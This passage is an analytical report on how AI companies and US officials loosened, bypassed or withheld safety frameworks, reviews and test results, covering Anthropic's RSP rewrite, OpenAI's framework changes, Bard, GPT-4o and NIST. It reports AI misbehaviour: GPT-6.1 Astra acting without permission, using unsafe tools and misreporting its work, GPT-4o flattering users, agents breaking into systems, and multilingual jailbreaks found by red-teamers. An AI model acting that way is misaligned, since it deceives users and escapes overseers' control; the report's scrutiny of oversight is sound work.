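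One new rule gives the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say. Both must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk competitors already create.

The board had to approve the rewrite, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that it did so only "very recently" before publication. Anthropic did not disclose in its announcement how the directors voted or what the Trust advised.

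### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's original plan depended on clear thresholds. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But it found that a model could pass most of the quick biology tests, which meant the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, or that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial with 153 novices, but the result was still ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial finished.

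Governments had also shifted towards putting competitiveness and growth first. The safeguards for the most capable models seemed to be more than one company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

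The central argument is that if a responsible developer paused, careless competitors would set the pace. Anthropic added that the developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, also wanted the rewrite because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, which gave everyone involved a motive to find that it had not. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure himself, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also thinks binding commitments are hard to choose well years in advance, and that a bad one diverts staff from more useful safety work.

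Karnofsky's argument for loosening the rule is unusual because it rests on protecting honest testing. It has some merit, since evaluators will probably write more candidly when their findings can't halt the company. But leaders can also ignore such findings more easily, and Karnofsky's remedy accepts this in exchange for more candor.

### The response from GovAI, METR and Mowshowitz

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were rather negative at first but became more favourable as they studied the text. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the pause commitment and honour it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but rely on an escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something in exchange. They preferred the last option because they thought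 honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep.

They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal of danger, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the danger too high but defends the release will not provoke the same reaction. They worried that other companies would copy the loosening without the new reporting. They also listed promises Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

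GovAI's strongest criticism was that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign hard for regulation to solve it, and that Anthropic had done less than its own argument called for. Dario Amodei has since partly answered this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

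METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. METR's Chris Painter, quoted by Mowshowitz, saw Anthropic's rewrite as a shift into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the public roadmaps and risk reporting but was concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Regular Risk Reports partly address this concern because Anthropic must restate the overall risk at least twice a year, but no level of reported risk obliges it to do anything in particular.

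Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic breached trust by breaking a promise it had benefited from, though he accepts that a pause might have made no sense and that it was better to admit this early than on the day the commitment fell due. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. According to critics, the company used that impression to recruit people who cared about safety and to dismiss those who doubted it. Mowshowitz adds that only public anger enforced the old commitments, so a company that responds to that anger by no longer making commitments also removes the enforcement.

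Anthropic's defenders reply that the company always reserved the right to amend the policy and that none of its versions made clear what "commitment" meant. Thomas, more candidly, conceded that the 2023 text and many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected "pretty poor judgement". He still thought version 3.0 was the better policy. The right to amend allowed Anthropic to change the text, but someone who took a job there because of the pause commitment still has a grievance.

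### Was the rewrite an override?

Version 3.0 was plainly a revision, since Anthropic used its amendment procedure and published its reasons. It was also an override only if leaders set aside what the technical staff recommended, and no public evidence shows evaluators or security engineers asking to keep the old text. The available evidence mildly suggests that leaders did not override the staff. Karnofsky, a staff member who advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, says he spent about a year pushing for the change. Thomas and another Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, defended the result. But employees who disagreed had less reason to say so in public.

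Trained scientists such as Kaplan and Amodei backed the new text, but their expertise covered only part of the decision. They were well placed to judge whether tests could show whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the step from that judgment to the new policy was not scientific. Under version 2.2, doubt about whether a model was safely below a threshold counted against release. Anthropic's evidence showed that such doubt would be common, but not that the company should go ahead despite it. Anthropic justified going ahead with a prediction about competitors and governments.

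On the public record, this revision gave leaders more discretion but was probably not an override. Its main effect will be on future decisions. Under the old text, a chief executive who wanted to release a highly capable model without the required safeguards had to break or amend the policy, and either would have been visible. Under the new text, he can weigh the staff's assessment against what competitors are doing and release the model within the rules. Because he is less bound by the staff's findings, he will need to override staff less often.

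### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which had until then covered the danger that a model might manipulate people on a large scale, for instance to swing an election. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI set five criteria for the capabilities it would track. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not something people could already do without the model), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities, and put nuclear and radiological risk on a research list for dangers that did not yet meet the criteria. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

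A tracked capability can delay a model's release, whereas usage rules and misuse investigations mostly apply after it. At that point OpenAI can ban an account but cannot undo an influence campaign that has already worked.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) report that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An independent safety researcher who asked not to be named found it reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. This technical argument is fair, because a threshold that nobody can measure gives little protection. But it would also have justified keeping persuasion on the research list, where OpenAI put other risks it could not yet measure well.

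Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought it would be troubling if companies dropped risks from their frameworks just as their models "seem to be inching up" on them. When OpenAI announced the change, it did not discuss how close its models were to a score that would have blocked a release, and it did not publish the technical staff's recommendation. The revision has stated reasons and a plausible technical basis, but without this information outsiders cannot tell whether it was also an override.

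Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI's updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular use. He said OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall to see the framework updated.

### Duties that depend on competitors

In the same revision, OpenAI reserved the option to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI might release a model posing "critical" risk if a competitor had already done so. OpenAI's wording is more guarded and includes conditions, but Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, read it as advance notice of a race to the bottom.

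Anthropic had made some of its duties conditional from the start, and it widened the exception each time it rewrote the policy.

| Framework | What has to happen first | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards if its own added risk is small, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
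| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements after confirming that the risk has really changed, announcing the adjustment, and judging that it will not meaningfully raise the overall risk; its safeguards must remain the more protective |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing | Stay with its own plan, and follow the stricter recommendations only if it is confident that competitors are doing so or if it has a clear lead |

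The change in the last row reverses the default. Until 2026 Anthropic started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them, whereas it now starts from the more modest ones and needs a reason to go further. But it also added a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the cost is comparable.

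All these clauses draw on the idea that a company adds little danger by doing what others already do, which is much more true of some dangers than others. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one unguarded model, so a second one of equal ability adds little danger. The risk of an accident, however, grows with each careless developer. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of losing control of its own system. With two developers, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0%. With three, it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, so the third adds almost its full 2%. A competitor's recklessness is therefore a reasonable ground for relaxing a filter on biology questions but a poor one for relaxing controls on a model that might sabotage its developer. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2024 clause don't distinguish between these cases, although anyone who honestly applied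 the requirement that the added risk be small would have to.

Applying these clauses also requires judging what competitors are doing, and companies know little about each other's internal models or safeguards. Executives make this judgement, and they hear about the competition every day and have a commercial interest in the answer.

### A narrower definition before a launch

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard with a footnote that took effect on 14 May 2025. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, even those whom no state had compromised. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

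A clear example is a skilled engineer who wants to steal a model and sell it. The old exclusion did not cover him because no government is involved, so the security measures had to stop him. After the change, they no longer had to, but Anthropic still described the standard as high protection against "non-state attackers", which include him.

Karnofsky's account suggests that the staff had never agreed on what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had always aimed for weaker protection. If the second group was right, Anthropic used the footnote to settle an ambiguity, but if the first was right, it used the footnote to change a standard it was about to miss.

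The timing fits both accounts. A launch gives executives a motive to lower a requirement, but it is also when people first have to certify that they have met it, and may be when they first read it closely. Anthropic could have avoided much of the suspicion by settling the definition months earlier, before a release depended on it.

### Changes since then

Anthropic amended version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026, then made no further changes through mid-November. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In July it reduced the required internal audience for full Risk Reports from all staff with regular security clearance to at least 200 employees, and required the public versions to show where it had removed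 material. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still in force in September 2026.

The roadmap has produced at least one clear result. In February Anthropic set a goal that by January 2027 it would be at least as good at finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run from April to September, and met the goal on 6 October. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's assessment, because it set the target and ran the comparison itself, but the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have clearly missed it. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the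 October roadmap also promised a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

Semafor reported that, at the time of the rewrite, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. At the end of November, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new frontier models, delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no particular safety risk had prompted the training delay. He still called a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

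In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubted that last promise because Amodei had not explained how he would discover that he was wrong. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit his own mistake publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks of delayed training is a short pause by that test, though Amodei described the delays as costly. Anthropic's leaders chose the length and could end the delay early without amending the RSP.

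## How company leaders set aside a safety recommendation without changing the rules

Rewriting a safety framework takes months and lets critics compare the two published versions. A leader who only wants to release one product can keep the rules and weaken the recommendation made under them. The leader can edit the reviewers' report, classify the release so that no review applies, allow too little time for testing, or give another measure, such as how much users like the product, more weight than the reviewers' judgement.

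Most of the documented cases concern chatbots that gave bad advice or flattered people, rather than the catastrophic dangers that safety frameworks cover. Two cases date from before September 2023, when Anthropic published the first of its frameworks, and reviewers at that time worked under internal procedures. But the conflict was much the same. The staff responsible for assessing a release had given their view, or were due to give it, and the company went ahead based on someone else's view.

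### Editing the reviewers' report

In March 2023, Google was about to launch Bard, a chatbot meant to answer ChatGPT. Two members of its Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, assessed Bard and recommended blocking the release because they thought it was not ready, despite its safeguards, according to two people quoted in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Those sources said that the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the assessment document and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

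Gennai disputes part of this. She told the newspaper that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". In her reported reply about the missing recommendation, she did not deny removing it but said that Bard's experimental status put the launch decision outside her reviewers' remit. The removal is therefore fairly well established, even though the original sources are anonymous. It is unclear whether she also softened the description of the risks, because her account conflicts with theirs.

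She also said the launch wasn't solely her decision. In Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), she described passing the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google replied in Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) that users and commentators had recognised the release as cautious and limited.

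An executive who reads the reviewers' recommendation not to launch and launches anyway knowingly overrides them. If the document reached those senior leaders without the recommendation, they may not have known that they were overriding anyone. Neither newspaper establishes whether they learned of the recommendation some other way.

Managers can legitimately correct factual mistakes in a draft, and there are good reasons to keep the account of the risks separate from the decision about what to do. But that separation only works if reviewers know about it before they write, and if someone still tells the people in charge that the reviewers object.

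Gennai was under pressure from above. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told a council of research and safety executives that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release the company's AI. In a recording reviewed by The New York Times, Gennai summed up Walker's message to her staff as "Let's get in line." The recording is solid evidence of what she told her staff but weaker evidence of what Walker said.

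Employees who tried Bard before the launch had reported that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its answers about scuba diving would likely cause serious injury or death. Neither newspaper reported that anyone was harmed by following such advice, though both were writing within weeks of the launch.

### Classifying a release so that review does not apply

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the faults of products the company called "experiments". According to Gennai, the label also limited what her reviewers could say. A label can even keep a product from being reviewed at all.

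A joint OpenAI and Microsoft review panel, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), assessed models before release. It was separate from either company's board of directors. Microsoft nevertheless gave users in India a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before the panel had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described this in the *Musk v. Altman* trial, as reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft has admitted part of this account. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, the company first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 and confirmed it only after a magazine investigation in 2026.

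The evidence for the recommendation is the weakest part of the record. Madhyamam reports second-hand that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. If that report is wrong, Microsoft skipped a review but did not override a finding, because the panel had not made one yet. Microsoft's reported statements cover which model it used, but not why it didn't wait. Microsoft had its own responsible AI rules, but five current and former employees told The New York Times that it did not enforce them consistently.

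Campbell testified that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Users in India appear to have encountered a misbehaving Microsoft chatbot months before it became notorious in the United States (Fortune, 2023). But Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, so the users' complaints may not have involved GPT-4.

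OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's directors about the test in India. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, lists this among the reasons they came to distrust him. It adds that he told them the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one. Madhyamam contradicts the summary's account of the India test, reporting that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the deployment at the time, in which case Altman could not have told the directors about it.

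A later attempt to exempt a model failed. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman told her the legal department had determined that a new GPT model did not need to go through the safety panel. She checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati then sent the model through the panel to be safe.

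Murati said under oath that Altman's statement was not true. OpenAI has played the episode down, and a misunderstanding between two busy executives is possible. Murati now runs a competitor, which gives her a reason to be harsh. But she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), so a long-standing wish to be rid of him does not explain her testimony well. She saved the review because she doubted the exemption enough to ask the lawyer who had supposedly granted it.

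How a company classifies a model can also affect what the public sees. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that SplxAI, an outside testing firm, then found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring before publishing a safety report (Fortune, 2025). Without a report, people outside the company can't tell whether it skipped the tests or ignored their results.

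### Shortening the time for tests

When company leaders set a launch date, they limit the time left for safety testing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the company's first major model to go through the Preparedness Framework. According to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet the leaders' launch date, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of three anonymous sources said.

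OpenAI accepted the basic facts but disputed what they meant. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team, who spoke anonymously with the company's knowledge, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

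The team had also prepared for the short schedule. It held dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. In April the team agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

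Employees complained about the schedule, but even they expected GPT-4o to pass, so leaders didn't reject a finding about the model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on time and promised to allow longer in future.

A short test can produce a reassuring result even if no one changes the rules. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts, and testers can make 3,000 attempts in four weeks. The chance that they see at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. In one week they can make only 750 attempts, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.999⁷⁵⁰, or about 53%. The fallback plan was a real safeguard, but it depended on the tests finding the problem.

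The argument for hurrying is that companies can fix a product after launch. In an internal email from March 2023 that The New York Times saw, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later, because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot's tone, which the developer can change overnight, but bad for anything the developer can't take back.

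In July 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman delayed the release of an open-weight model, which users can download and keep. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes his post announcing that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It was the model's second delay that summer. Altman did not say whether his staff had asked for the extra time, so he may have been following their advice or being stricter than they were.

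### Letting users' approval outweigh the testers

The clearest admission by a company concerns an update to the same GPT-4o model, which OpenAI prepared for ChatGPT in April 2025. The update looked good in automated tests and in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to the new and old versions. But some of the expert testers who talk to a model by hand before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

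In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described deciding whether a few people's subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back a model update with good metrics. It launched the update on 25 April because the users who had tried the model liked it. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote that launching had been the wrong call.

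The company was describing its own mistake, so there is little reason to doubt the sequence of events. But it wrote "we" throughout and didn't identify who made the decision. It also didn't report that the testers asked anyone to stop the launch, so this is an override only if their unease counts as a recommendation.

User approval was a particularly poor measure to weigh against the testers' concerns. People tend to enjoy flattery, so the fault the testers had partly noticed could raise the A/B results. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal, which it thought had weakened the model's resistance to sycophancy. User approval had therefore helped create the problem and then helped the update pass. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that might have contradicted the good A/B results.

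The decision looks more defensible without hindsight. A large company gets vague complaints about almost every product, and if it halted a launch for every such complaint, it would release nothing. To fix the problem, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even if the evidence was only indirect or qualitative and A/B tests looked good.

Google had earlier considered letting speed outweigh a safety score. It rated products on several measures of readiness, and in December 2022 Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety still had to reach 100%, but for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", according to Bloomberg. She said this before the reviewers assessed Bard, so it was more like choosing an acceptable level of risk than explaining away a bad result. Writing the new level down would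 have been better still, since "or something" leaves room to change it after the score is known.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

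In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had and hadn't done. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. Persistence makes a model more useful to customers, but may also make it more inclined to push past a limit.

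OpenAI had faced a similar choice with the GPT-4o update, which was better by one measure and worse by another, but with GPT-6.1 Astra it chose caution. There are several plausible reasons. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from scored evaluations, which are harder to dismiss than a feeling. The company had promised in 2025 to let such problems block a launch. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database, so a further incident would have been very damaging. It had also begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it had a strong new model to sell in the meantime.

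No published account identifies who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his designate would normally make it, though the board's Safety and Security Committee could have insisted on a halt. Jain's public role suggests that the safety staff's findings prevailed, but it does not show whether the staff recommended shelving the model or whether an executive first argued for launching it. If leaders followed the staff's advice, there was no override. If they refused a narrower release that the staff would have accepted, they overrode the staff toward greater caution.

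Before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had already moved some of this judgement to an earlier stage. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) that can block Astra and similar models before employees start using them. Leaders can respect a block more easily at that point because nobody has yet announced a release date or promised the model to customers.

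### Which cases become public

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often leaders override their reviewers, or how often it ends badly, because reporters hear about a decision when it causes visible trouble or upsets someone enough to talk. They have little to write about when an executive overrules a reviewer and turns out to be right, or when a reviewer says no and the executive accepts it.

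A hypothetical example illustrates how large the distortion can be. Suppose reviewers at several companies make 100 recommendations to hold back a release. Leaders follow 70 and override 30, and six of the overrides end badly.

| What happened | True number | Chance that the public hears of it | Number the public hears of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders agreed to hold back | 70 | 1 in 35 | 2 |
| Leaders overrode, and it ended well | 24 | 1 in 12 | 2 |
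| Leaders overrode, and it ended badly | 6 | 1 in 2 | 3 |

Leaders override their reviewers 30% of the time, and one in five overrides ends badly. A reader of the news would know of seven cases, five of them overrides, and would conclude that leaders override their reviewers about 70% of the time and that most overrides end badly.

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times, and company leaders did not override that decision. The newspaper gave Meena only a few sentences, as background to the story of Bard. It is hard to say whether Google was right to keep Meena back, because nobody saw how it would have behaved in public. When leaders override a refusal, people can at least see what happens after the release, although a good outcome may only mean that the company was lucky.

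Other kinds of selection skew the public record in different directions. Companies like to announce their own restraint, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and the open-weight model, so the public probably hears about expensive delays more often than small ones. Sworn evidence is more reliable than an anonymous quotation, but the parties to a lawsuit choose which episodes to ask about. The testimony about OpenAI's safety panel came out because Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was suing OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers then got Campbell to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

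The public also doesn't learn about overrides that leave no evidence. Reporters learned of the Bard recommendation because people who knew what the original document said told them. If those people had kept quiet, the only surviving version might have been the one without the recommendation.

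## How political officials rewrite or withhold public guidance and test results

An executive at a company can change a reviewer's report before anyone outside sees it. That is harder at NIST, because the agency publishes its drafts for comment. Political officials have mostly intervened before drafting, by setting the task and choosing some of the words, or afterwards, by deciding whether to release the result to the public.

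### How NIST makes guidance

The AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to finding and controlling the dangers of AI systems, went through the full procedure. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the agency asked the public for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The work took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organisations. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page links to the feedback, so readers can compare what critics asked for with the final text.

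NIST still seeks public comment on its draft guidance. In December 2025, it released a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity and allowed 45 days for comments before preparing the first formal draft, according to the National Law Review. In August 2026, it gave readers two months to comment on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft guide to testing.

Outside engineers who comment on a draft can catch technical mistakes, but they can do much less about NIST's mandate, the vocabulary officials have told it to use, or a decision not to publish.

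Elected officials are entitled to set the mandate, and they often do so without changing the technical work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, called for new standards for high-security data centres. NIST staff analysed the threats, wrote a draft and invited comments until September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that companies take such drafts seriously, even though they are voluntary, because federal contractors must now follow an earlier NIST security publication and others have become part of what regulators expect. Wording that an official removes from voluntary guidance may therefore be missing later from a binding contract.

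A new mandate can also interfere with an agency's technical work. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's guidance was voluntary. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that the centre (CAISI) was also given the job of arguing against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A government can legitimately assign that job, but it can conflict with measuring how dangerous the same technologies are, because a bad test result gives foreign regulators an argument for regulating them.

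### Changing the vocabulary

In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the outside organisations that contribute to the AI Safety Institute's research through a consortium. The instructions dropped terms such as "AI safety" and "AI fairness". They applied to future work, so they did not change existing findings. But these organisations choose projects partly by what the agency asks for, so researchers now had less reason to propose measuring, for example, whether a model treats job applicants differently by race.

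In May 2026, the word "safety" was removed from the consortium's name, which became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals" such as innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out the president's Action Plan (The National, 2026).

The name turned out to describe the work poorly. NIST later planned a task group in the same consortium on monitoring and containing AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Keeping a powerful system under its operators' control is one of the field's central safety problems. Staff can sometimes continue the same work under a name their superiors prefer, although the word "fairness" has not come back in a similar way.

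The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs NIST to remove every mention of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its already finished AI Risk Management Framework. The plan justifies the change on free speech grounds and calls for the AI that government buys to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

A serious argument for this is that somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation, and a government agency that encourages companies to suppress it may end up encouraging them to suppress opinions. Whether to run that risk is a question of values, on which the 240 organisations had no special authority. But the plan offers no evidence that the framework was technically wrong about any of the three subjects. By this report's definitions, carrying out the instruction would override the people who wrote the text. It could also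 be a proper revision if NIST publishes a draft with reasons and takes comments as it did the first time.

NIST has not published a new version. More than a year after the order, its website still showed the 2023 text, under a notice that a revision was in progress and that the White House had asked for these deletions.

How much NIST will have to change depends on how literally it reads the order. The executive summary of the 2023 framework contains none of the three terms, but it warns that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and harm "the environment, and the planet" as well as people. It also lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. If NIST reads the order literally, it could keep all of that and remove a handful of phrases elsewhere. If it follows the spirit of the order, it might remove fairness from what the framework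 measures, which would change how companies test their products.

The law firm Arnold & Porter told clients in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies that rely on the framework and still want to guard against these risks may have to supplement it. They are free to do so, but they would lose the shared reference, and a compliance officer would find it harder to ask for money for bias testing once the government's guide no longer mentions the subject.

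The largest change in vocabulary came in autumn 2026, when an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine-learning systems that refers throughout to "SI systems" and "Agentic SI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, although the bulletin describes the draft's terminology as consistent with the research literature. An engineer could reasonably wonder whether the guidance covers an ordinary spam filter. The new wording doesn't seem to have harmed the analysis of attacks. The public can point out the confusion in comments until 18 December, but NIST can't repeal the executive order that requires the term.

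### The red-teaming study that NIST kept back

In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a test of AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers spent two days trying to make the products misbehave. They found 139 new ways round the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. The participants' report was finished before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, but NIST never published it.

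The organisers describe the design in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They chose the testers from the 30 best performers in an earlier online exercise with 457 participants. Four companies submitted products, and the testers worked in two teams. They had to provoke failures in six categories of risk from NIST's generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, which covers dangers such as disinformation and leaks of private data. They then had to judge whether the companion was useful as a guide to testing. The paper doesn't give the figure of 139, and it refers to the agency behind the conference exercise only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

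The figure of 139 means little by itself, because it depends on how many people were looking, how long they looked, and whether they counted two similar tricks as one or two. The details were more useful. Testers found that Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, would give information about joining terrorist groups if they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. That suggests a weakness in safety training outside English, which other developers could have checked for. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four participants probably learned about their own products, but the report that would have informed everyone else didn't come out.

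Testers also reported that some of NIST's risk categories were too vague to use. NIST therefore already had technical evidence for revising the guidance when the White House ordered a revision on different grounds.

Several people told WIRED that the agency withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. They did not describe an order from anyone in that administration. If they are right, managers under the outgoing leadership withheld the report because they guessed their successors would dislike it. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity. Another theory is that the government's interest had moved to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

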